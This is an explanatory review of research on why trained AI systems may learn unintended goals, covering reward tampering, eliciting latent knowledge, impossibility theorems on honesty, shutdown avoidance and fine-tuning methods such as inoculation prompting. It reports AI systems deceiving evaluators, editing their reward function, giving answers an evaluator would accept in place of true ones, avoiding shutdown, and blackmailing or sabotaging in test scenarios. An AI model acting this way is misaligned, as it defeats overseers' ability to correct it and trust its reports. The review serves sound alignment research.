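Designers could try to correct the agent by marking some rewards as mistakes. One of the podcast's hosts suggested holding paper in front of the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards were not real. Cohen answered that telling the agent this also requires a physical channel, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", and it fits the data as well as before.

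The other examples have the same difficulty. In the strawberry example, a third person, User3, could override User2 when a fake gets through, but the AI can then model and manipulate User3. In the apricot problem, a second signal, Q, could mark rewards that the agent got by cheating. Arbital notes that an agent whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with Q too.

Such corrections may still be worth something. Cohen points out that each one makes the camera hypothesis a little more complicated and leaves the box hypothesis as it was. Enough of them might make the agent ignore the camera hypothesis altogether, and Cohen would like people to study whether this could work. Arbital's version is to supply Q while the agent discovers one way of cheating after another, and then switch it off and see whether the agent has learned to avoid cheating in general. Both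 ideas depend on how the learner generalises from the corrections, because the corrected data still fit the unwanted hypothesis. (Other designs try to remove the incentive to tamper instead.)

### Three reasons that a misaligned goal can keep earning reward

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) extend the argument from predictions to goals. Their main heuristic is that, all else equal, an AI is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They give three reasons why a goal the designers don't want might consistently correlate with reward.

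The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. If human supervisors often reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, an AI can learn to be as convincing as possible, because this gets more reward than telling the truth. In the bug-repair graph, this is a fault in the link from T to M. Ngo and colleagues describe a case from 2017 in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only looked as if it was holding the ball, and the supervisors rewarded it.

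They also expect that an AI may fixate on the feedback mechanism, with a goal such as making the recorded number as high as possible. This concerns the links after M and, like Cohen's camera, does not require any error in the reward. A 2025 revision of the paper adds an example from simulated tasks, where language models had been rewarded for milder forms of cheating that did not involve changing the reward function. The models occasionally went on to edit the function so that it always returned a high reward, although nobody had trained them to.

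The remaining reason is spurious correlation, as in CoinRun and in Keys and Chests. Ngo and colleagues agree that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many of these correlations, though not necessarily all. They give the example of acquiring resources, which might stay correlated with success because it helps with so many real-world tasks. Designers can easily add mazes with too many keys, but they would find it much harder to come up with varied real jobs in which money and computing power are no use.

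So variety solves only part of the problem. It works against by-products and some means to the goal, but it does not remove errors that all the supervisors share, and it can't remove the feedback mechanism, because every rewarded task has one.

Some evidence suggests that more capable systems pick up consistent errors more quickly. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers put falsely labelled examples into a language model's prompt. Smaller models commonly ignored the false labels, while larger models could detect the pattern and so produced more falsehoods. Because the models were learning from a prompt rather than a reward, the experiments support the claim about noticing consistent errors better than the claim about goals.

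The step from prediction to goals is the weakest part of the case. The screening-off argument proves that, apart from coincidences, M predicts the recorded reward at least as well as T and is at least as stable, but not that a system trained on that reward will try to bring M about. Ngo and colleagues offer only a heuristic, qualified by "all else equal". Only experiments can show how often trained systems come to pursue features like M.

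### Varying the graders

Supporters of varied training can reasonably reply that designers should vary the graders too. Suppose the designers have two sets of tests, written independently, and each set gives the wrong result for 5% of repaired bugs and 5% of unrepaired ones. Environment A gives reward for passing the first set, and environment B gives reward for passing the second. The agent repairs half of its bugs in each environment.

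| Feature | Chance of reward in A, with and without the feature | Chance of reward in B, with and without the feature | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repaired | 86%, 14% | 86%, 14% | Yes |
| First tests pass | 90%, 10% | 82%, 18% | No |
| Second tests pass | 82%, 18% | 90%, 10% | No |
| Whichever tests are in use pass | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | Yes |

In environment B, the first tests do not affect the reward. Passing them is only evidence that the agent repaired the bug, and the bug is repaired in 95% of the cases where they pass. The chance of reward after a pass is therefore 0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14, or about 0.82, compared with 0.90 in environment A.

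If the list of variables contains only the repair and the two test results, T is the only one that passes by itself. Invariant causal prediction would still return nothing, because the agent earns reward half the time in both environments and so the empty set passes too. If the designers add a third environment with easier bugs, the empty set fails and the method returns {T}. The designers have then used this method to find the intended goal without measuring it perfectly.

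The last row of the table is the problem because "whichever tests are in use pass" is as stable as the repair and predicts the reward better, at 90% against 86%. Once it is on the list, invariant causal prediction again returns nothing, and a method that selects the best stable predictor chooses it over T. It has the position that M had in the original graph, since repairs affect the reward only through the tests in use. The designers could make it unstable by changing how results turn into reward, but that would also make T unstable.

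A system that understands how its training works could represent this feature simply as "the result that counts", even though it looks like an artificial combination of two unrelated sets of tests when we write it as "the first tests in A or the second tests in B". Whether "the result that counts" is simpler than "the bug is gone" depends on the learner, and we can't tell which is simpler from the table.

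The favourable result for T also depends on conditions that real graders rarely meet, such as being equally accurate. If the second set of tests lets through 40% of unrepaired bugs, the relation between T and the reward changes, just as it did with the thin tests. Designers who vary their graders widely will almost certainly end up with some that are more accurate than others.

The graders' mistakes must also be independent. Suppose both sets of tests run for one minute, so neither can detect a bug that appears only after an hour. Then "no fault in the first minute" is stable across both environments, and it predicts the reward better than a real repair does. Likewise, replacing User2 with fifty people doesn't help if they all stand at the same distance from the pedestal and a plastic strawberry looks real from there.

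Varying the graders is still useful in practice. It exposes any feature tied to one grader, such as code that recognises the inputs of the first tests. If the agent can't tell which tests are in use, it has to write a program that passes both sets, which is harder to fake than a program that passes one. With enough different graders, repairing the bug may become the easiest way to pass. That is a good reason to expect better behaviour while the graders are hard to fool, but an agent that pursues "the result that counts" will stop making repairs once it finds an easier way to get that result.

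### Which link is a signal about?

Cohen took the terms "distal" (for the box hypothesis) and "proximal" (for the camera hypothesis) from philosophy of mind, where distal content is an old problem. Certain cells in a toad's brain fire when a worm is nearby. The worm makes them fire by way of a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina, so why is the signal about the worm and not the image? Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discuss three well-known answers. Karen Neander's is that the image carries information about the worm but not the other way round, and the signal is about the thing at the far end of that relation. Ruth Millikan looks at what uses the signal. A frog's prey-catching system survived because it caught food, so the signal that guides it is about food. Critics reply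 that the frog also needed the image to catch the food. Fred Dretske considers an animal that can detect the same thing in several ways, such as a snake by sight or sound. Its inner signal can't be about the sight alone or the sound alone, so it seems to be about the snake.

Dretske's answer is the philosophical counterpart of varying the graders, and he saw that it has the same weakness, because the signal could be about "this sight or that sound". His solution was that some animals can keep learning new signs of a snake, so no fixed list of sights and sounds can be what the signal is about. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. Garson defends Dretske by arguing that the mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the animal learns to use, and no finite list captures that function.

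For an AI, the counterpart would be to keep introducing new graders. That rules out the goal of passing any fixed list of tests, but not the goal of passing whichever tests are in use, which covers each new grader as soon as the designers start using it.

Millikan's answer relies on a fact about frogs that doesn't hold for trained agents. A frog that snaps at an image when there is no fly stays hungry, so natural selection favoured frogs whose signals coincided with real food. But an agent that passes the tests without repairing the bug still receives its full reward, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. Neander's rule would pick out the repair, because a test result carries information about the code. However, the rule is for interpreting existing signals, and nothing in ordinary training makes an agent's goal conform to it.

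## The view that no feedback on behaviour can single out the intended goal

Suppose that in training, the bug-repair agent's tests pass exactly when the bug is gone. An agent that aims to repair bugs and one that aims to pass the tests can then behave identically and earn the same reward in every training environment. Their behaviour differs only later, when the tests first miss a bug. Some researchers conclude that feedback on behaviour, however accurate, can't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal.

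### Two ways to answer questions about a diamond

The argument comes from work on getting AI systems to answer questions honestly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, but some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly, so the designers would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

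To do this, the designers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. It learns from examples labelled by people, who can only label situations they understand. The designers therefore use cases where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in harder cases.

At least two reporters fit these examples. A "direct translator" looks up the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage. If a thief steals the diamond but leaves the camera showing it in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator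 answers that it is there.

Any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, because the simulator reproduces it. If there are no mistakes, the two reporters do equally well in training, and Christiano and colleagues write that "it's not obvious which one gradient descent would find". (Gradient descent is the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors.)

### Labels from someone who knows more

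The natural response is to get labels from someone who knows more than a person watching the footage. Christiano and colleagues consider several versions of this idea and look for a counterexample to each.

In one version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then supplies the label. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits number 9. A watcher checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't, so a reporter that simulates the watcher gets this example wrong. But a reporter that simulates an extremely thorough watcher, who checks all 100 flaws, gets it right. That reporter will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

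AI assistants could teach people the physics, but a reporter could then simulate the best-informed person this teaching can produce. The predictor may still know more than that person. Training a network to predict how proteins fold might be much easier than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

Better labels rule out the cruder simulators, but a simulator of the new labeller always fits the new labels just as well. The bug-repair agent had the same problem with new sets of tests, because the goal of passing "whichever tests are in use" fit every new set.

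*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to train a language model to do better than the best available labeller. The method conditions the model on the quality of the oversight, which varies during training, so that in deployment the model can draw on what it knows about an "ideal" evaluator. No ideal evaluator exists to supply training examples, so the model has to extrapolate from imperfect evaluators. It might extrapolate to the truth, or to a very careful evaluator with the same blind spots.

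### Putting the evaluator in the diagram

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with separate symbols for facts about the world, the agent's decisions and the training objective. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see the variable when it decides.

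In one of their examples, an agent labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and a human engineer judges the labels. Y is whether the code is really correct, D is the agent's answer, E is the engineer's verdict on the code, and U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise:

Y → E → U ← D

The training code is simple enough for the engineer to see whether it is correct. Later the agent meets code with subtle faults that the engineer can't detect. The engineer then can't observe Y and has to guess it from whatever is visible. The diagram never has a direct arrow from Y to U, because designers can't base a reward on something they can't observe.

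Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer given what it sees. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman is honest but not truthful. They prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore makes honesty the best policy in training, so any problem must come from how the agent generalises.

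The alternative to an honest agent is an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct. It is the same as the human simulator, except that the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

### Why ambiguous training can produce the wrong goal

The first result is a lemma that applies to any goal, not only honesty. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training environment. CoinRun training was ambiguous in roughly this way between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The objectives diverge substantially if, in some other environment, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly on the first.

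Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable on a set of environments if its policy is optimal in all of them. The lemma applies to training that could output any agent robustly capable on the training environments. If such training is ambiguous between the intended objective and one that diverges substantially from it, the training may output an agent that pursues the wrong objective in new environments.

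The proof constructs an agent that acts optimally for the wrong objective everywhere. In training, any behaviour that is optimal for the wrong objective is also optimal for the intended one, so this agent counts as robustly capable and training may produce it. In the environment where the objectives diverge, the agent is just as competent but does very badly on the intended objective.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes in training

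If the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, the outcome is worse. Suppose some of the training code has timing faults, which the agent can recognise but the engineer misses 70% of the time. For such code, answering "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.3 and answering "correct" earns 0.7, so an agent that maximises reward will give the false answer.

If the engineer missed only 30% of these faults, the true answer would earn 0.7, still more than any other answer. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake "learnable" only if the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given everything the agent can see. Random slips, like the flipped labels in Colored MNIST, usually don't meet this condition.

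They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The agent is rewarded for matching the evaluator, so its optimal answer is the evaluator's most likely verdict. To show that the agent doesn't believe this answer, they use an earlier theorem by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It shows that an agent that performs nearly optimally under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of that environment. The agent's own best guess about the code is therefore right, but the agent gives a different answer.

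The theorem calls such an agent an evaluation simulator, which claims slightly more than the proof shows. The proof shows only what the agent answers in the training environments where the mistakes occur. An agent that called code with timing faults correct, but was honest about everything else, could earn just as much reward in those environments. The earlier theorem also assumes that the agent's decision affects nothing in the environment except the reward. That is reasonable for an agent that only labels code, but not for one that rewrites it.

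### When the evaluator is perfect in training

The paper takes its title from a result about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training is then ambiguous between "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer", because the two answers are always the same in training. They differ on code with faults that the engineer can't see, where an agent that is best at matching the engineer does badly at telling the truth. This case meets the conditions of the lemma, so training that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce the evaluation simulator.

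Together, the two theorems show why it is difficult to train an agent to pursue the truth rather than the evaluator's verdict. Designers need training examples where the two differ, but the reward follows the verdict, so those examples teach the agent to match the verdict. When the evaluator is right, the reward is right too, but it doesn't separate the two goals. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because the game kept rewarding the coin wherever it was, but an engineer who can't see a fault can't keep rewarding the truth in the same way.

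Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by planting the fault themselves, so that they know the answer and the engineer doesn't. The engineer and the designers' records together make a better evaluator, but the theorem still applies if that evaluator would ever be wrong outside training.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

An older version of this problem occurs in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour is not enough to identify its reward. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal.

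Some of this uncertainty is harmless. For example, adding 5 to the reward in every state does not change what an agent should do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. The remaining uncertainty matters because it is between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some other task.

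An observer who can choose the agent's tasks can remove most of the ambiguity about its goal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a small number of environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant, provided the agent's objective also favours some randomness in its choices.

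Varied training poses a different problem from inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent already has a fixed goal and each new environment gives the observer more evidence about it. In training, the designers are trying to instil the goal, and they have to supply the reward in each new environment themselves. If they add an environment where the engineer is wrong, they also add wrong rewards.

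Feedback also doesn't always need to identify the goal exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the remaining uncertainty is often unimportant, because every plausible reward function may lead to the same outcome in a given application. If people only use the code-labelling agent on code that the engineer could have judged correctly, an evaluation simulator is as good as an honest agent.

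### What behaviour can still rule out

Even if training behaviour doesn't identify an agent's goal, it may narrow down what the agent will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out by how much. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and always makes the best decision according to its internal model of the world. An observer sees the decisions and their results, but not the model.

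Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. In training, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 works for half. The problem is to predict which treatment the AI will prefer when it is then used on patients who also take a second drug that keeps everyone's blood pressure high.

The observer can't tell, because the 60% of patients who didn't already have high blood pressure could respond to the change in any way. The other patients give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole population (40% against 20%). If the 60% would all do well on treatment 0 and badly on treatment 1, treatment 1 ends up 40 points behind. If the opposite is true, it ends up 80 points ahead. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit the training data perfectly. Treatment 1 would work for 80% of the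 new patients and treatment 0 for 20% under the first model, compared with 40% and 80% under the second.

With different data, the observer could do better. Suppose 90% of patients had high blood pressure in training, and those patients gave treatment 1 a lead of 50 points across the whole population. The other 10% couldn't reverse that, so the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, no training data can rule out either treatment.

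All of this assumes the AI is pursuing the outcome the observer recorded, but it might have its own idea of health. If it counts at least 90% of the patients with a good recorded outcome as healthy, treatment 1's lead can be anywhere from −64 to +82 points, compared with −40 to +80 before. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea of health relates to the recorded outcome, the range is −100 to +100, and the observer has learned nothing about what the AI will do.

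So a good record in training is evidence about new situations to the extent that they overlap with the old ones. The code-labelling agent's record supports trusting it on similar code, but gives little reason to trust it on code written to fool the engineer.

### What "indifferent" means

The theorem about perfect evaluators applies only to training that is indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either of them. The theorem would therefore apply even to a training method that produced an honest agent every time, as long as the developers had no way of knowing that it did.

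With that definition, the conclusion that developers may get the evaluation simulator is close to the premise that they can't rule it out. The theorem adds that perfect behaviour in training is no reason to rule it out, since both agents behave perfectly there.

The paper's abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. This doesn't quite follow. An algorithm that scores only behaviour can still have a reliable tendency to find one of two agents with equal scores. Training in CoinRun had such a tendency. It was towards the wrong goal, but it shows that real training needn't be indifferent. (What produces such tendencies is a separate question, about the learner's own biases.)

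The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome. To get one, researchers have to assume something about which of the fitting goals training will produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains every reward function that makes the agent's training behaviour optimal. They then ask whether the agent would let someone shut it down in a situation unlike any in training.

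Swapping the rewards for situations that never came up in training doesn't affect training behaviour. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for being shut down with its reward for a state that the agent can return to again and again produces a goal that favours staying on, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly. This new goal also fits the training behaviour. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. With nine states, at least 90% of the goals that have a preference about shutdown would lead the agent to avoid it.

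The calculation also assumes that the agent cares enough about later rewards and that the new situation is cut off from every state visited in training. But the 90% figure depends mostly on the random draw, and it no longer applies if training favours some compatible goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the assumptions they would like future work to relax or investigate.

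### Training that is not indifferent

Designers can try to make training favour the honest agent by judging more than its answers. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to find where the predictor represents each human concept. They also consider penalising reporters that take a long time to compute their answers, or whose answers to different questions fit together suspiciously.

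They find a possible counterexample to each of these proposals, but they were looking for a method that works in the worst case, whatever the predictor is like. Several of the penalties do disfavour the simulator. They are unsure whether there is a fundamental obstacle, and Christiano at the time put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a system on data that distinguishes "an engineer wrote that this code is correct" from "this code is correct". Most text would be entered as the first kind of statement, a record of what somebody claimed. The second kind would usually be a hypothesis, and the system would learn to estimate its probability from all the evidence, including who claimed what. The objective is to match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would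 assign, so training is meant to favour the truth over what people say about it when the two differ.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, this training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that predictors like this are rare to begin with and that nothing in the training directly rewards the coordination. A small probability is compatible with the impossibility theorem, which only denies certainty. (Ward is an author of both papers.)

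Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting of statements must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also acknowledge that writing "this code is correct" as a factual statement doesn't fix its meaning, which has to come from the wider pattern of evidence. An evaluation simulator could treat the sentence as meaning "a careful engineer would find no fault in this code". The assumption that coordinated errors are rare also seems weakest here, because one simple rule would produce all of the simulator's errors.

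### Agents whose concepts differ from ours

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about the code refers to something in the agent's model. They leave out what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, where the AI's concepts don't match human ones. An AI might represent a room as a vast number of atoms, or forecast social trends without representing any individual's beliefs.

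In the most ambitious plan for better labels, people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best and then label examples with it. This plan fails because of ontology mismatch. The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people who used it could no longer answer the question they started with. Friedl and colleagues ask what would even count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model.

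Christiano and colleagues avoid the hardest cases by asking only about concrete matters with a clear answer, such as whether the diamond has left the room. The honest answer is then well defined, but reaching it may require a long translation. As the predictor's model grows larger and stranger, the direct translator must become more complicated, while the human simulator stays the same size because human reasoning doesn't change. Eventually the simulator becomes simpler than the translator, and a penalty on complexity will then favour it.

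## The view that the learner's own biases decide between goals

A penalty on complexity can make training favour some solutions over others, but this happens even without a penalty, because a network's design, starting state and training algorithm make some solutions easier to reach. Researchers call this tendency inductive bias. Some of them think it determines which goal an AI learns when several goals earn the same reward, and that designers can therefore influence the goal without improving the feedback. The theorem about perfect evaluators doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training that favours none of the goals over the others.

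### Why a proxy can be easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to be varied enough to make the agent competent, and some proxy for the intended goal has to correlate with reward in training but not later. Almost every real task meets both conditions, so designers can't use them to predict which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the learned goal depends mostly on inductive bias.

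On this view, an agent should learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn. The proxy may use simpler features, or features that the network's design favours. It may also be denser, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent signals to learn from. For the bug-repair agent, the number of passing tests can rise from 11 to 12 to 13 while the bug remains, whereas the bug itself is either fixed or not.

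They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but made them care more about food and love. They also cite earlier work showing that an agent with limited experience or computing power often earns more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. So a proxy goal isn't always a sign that training went badly.

It is hard to say in advance which features are "simpler", though. The maze agent that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose colour over shape. A more recent study of a similar agent, trained with the same algorithm, found that shape usually mattered more.

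### Predicting the goal from the training history

That study is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on a single object, and others on one object and then a second. The main analysis used 108 of these agents. Another 190 trained with a distractor object in the maze.

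Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. Agents that had only seen one object at a time had never been rewarded for choosing between two.

The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

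Some features attracted the agents much more strongly than others. Crosses attracted them most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went to crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond mostly went to red things.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither had earned any reward in the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it hardly developed a preference for the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

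Brown and Young explain these results with a small model of how preferences form. An object's value v, and the probability P that the agent goes for it when it is the only object there, are

v = φ · S w
P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Here φ lists the object's features, and w is a list of ten numbers that change during training. S is a fixed matrix that records how easily the network learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects the others. Training on an object changes w in proportion to

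(1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

where τ is a constant. The change shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ. Once the agent values the object enough to pursue it reliably, it stops learning about the object's other features.

We can calculate figures for the red cross example from the parameter values that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, assuming that each stage runs until learning stops and that the agent starts out neutral towards every object. After training on the red cross alone, about 67% of its value comes from its shape and 33% from its colour. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the red cross already has 42% of its final value before training on it begins, all from its colour. By the end of that training, 75% of its value comes from its colour and 25% from its shape. The reward during training on the red cross is the same in both cases.

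The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% on the first measure. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 87.1%, so what the agents had trained on mattered much more than the order.

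Those percentages are for the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low on agents they held out. When they fitted it only to one-stage agents, it also predicted two-stage agents fairly well. This is good evidence that a goal can be predicted from the training history, at least in one kind of maze, with one network design and a single training run for each agent. However, every candidate goal was an object in the maze.

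### Concepts that a model already has

The maze agents started from random parameters, but a language model has already learned a huge number of concepts from human text (pretraining) before its training on goals begins. On the optimistic version of this view, those concepts often include the intended goal, so a little feedback is enough to pick it out.

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others. Someone far from a tree doesn't need the position of every molecule, because a few facts about the tree carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. Wentworth expects many kinds of learner, including humans and AI systems, to converge on such summaries. If "tree" or "working program" is a natural abstraction, designers don't have to define it from scratch.

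In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested a related hope in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues). They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. This setup stood in for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves. When they added a term to the training loss that encouraged confident answers, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. It did better than the model that had labeled its training data, presumably because it already had the right concepts.

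The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to learning human goals. On that task, simple fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated GPT-2's, because pretraining text is full of human errors. In that case, the supervisor's judgement would be as prominent a concept in the model as the truth.

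Later experiments have tried to change which concept is prominent.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour in training

Suppose designers have a set of coding answers that pass the visible tests by cheating, and they can't afford better ones. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) keep the answers but add an instruction to each question during fine-tuning, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They remove the instruction when people use the model. They hope the model learns to cheat when asked to, and learns everything else in the answers as usual.

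When every training answer was a cheat, two of the four instructions tested raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of correct solutions above its level before fine-tuning. Unrelated instructions, such as a request not to write in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from changing the prompt between training and use.

In another of their settings, two goals agree in training. A user proposes an answer to a maths problem, the answer is always right, and the model learns to confirm it. "Confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" both fit the training data perfectly, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model often agreed with wrong answers too. Most instructions telling the model that the user was correct reduced this, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. The wording mattered a lot, though, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far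 better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

*Inoculation Prompting* by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, shows how selective the method can be. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When training included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and never in capitals.

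They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the broader bad behaviour for three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change broadly. In an experiment that directly supports this, they first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training, so the model's prior knowledge changed what it learned from the same answers.

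The explanation is incomplete, though. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But inoculation also worked on the 7-billion-parameter model, even though none of their instructions made it cheat before training.

Inoculation also has practical limits. Designers have to know about the unwanted behaviour beforehand, and preliminary tests suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked. The unwanted trait also remains in the model, tied to a narrower set of triggers. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which had not been used in training, could still bring back the broad misbehaviour in an inoculated model.

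### Teaching the reasons for an action

Two models can take the same action for different reasons, and training examples can state the intended reason. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop the models from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing people for crimes in fictional scenarios designed to elicit this behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

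They fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from similar scenarios, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. In one of these sets, the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. In a third set, a user instead faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

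| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | 15% |
| Assistant resists and explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set. Its quality depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

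Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before the usual chat training. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning in settings designed to teach harmlessness.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment that found a much smaller effect. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, and another on 230,000 about AIs choosing badly. Both then went through reinforcement learning on maths and coding, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first model gave better answers, as expected. In chat tests, the two mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither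 set. In tests where the models acted on their own, the three did not differ significantly.

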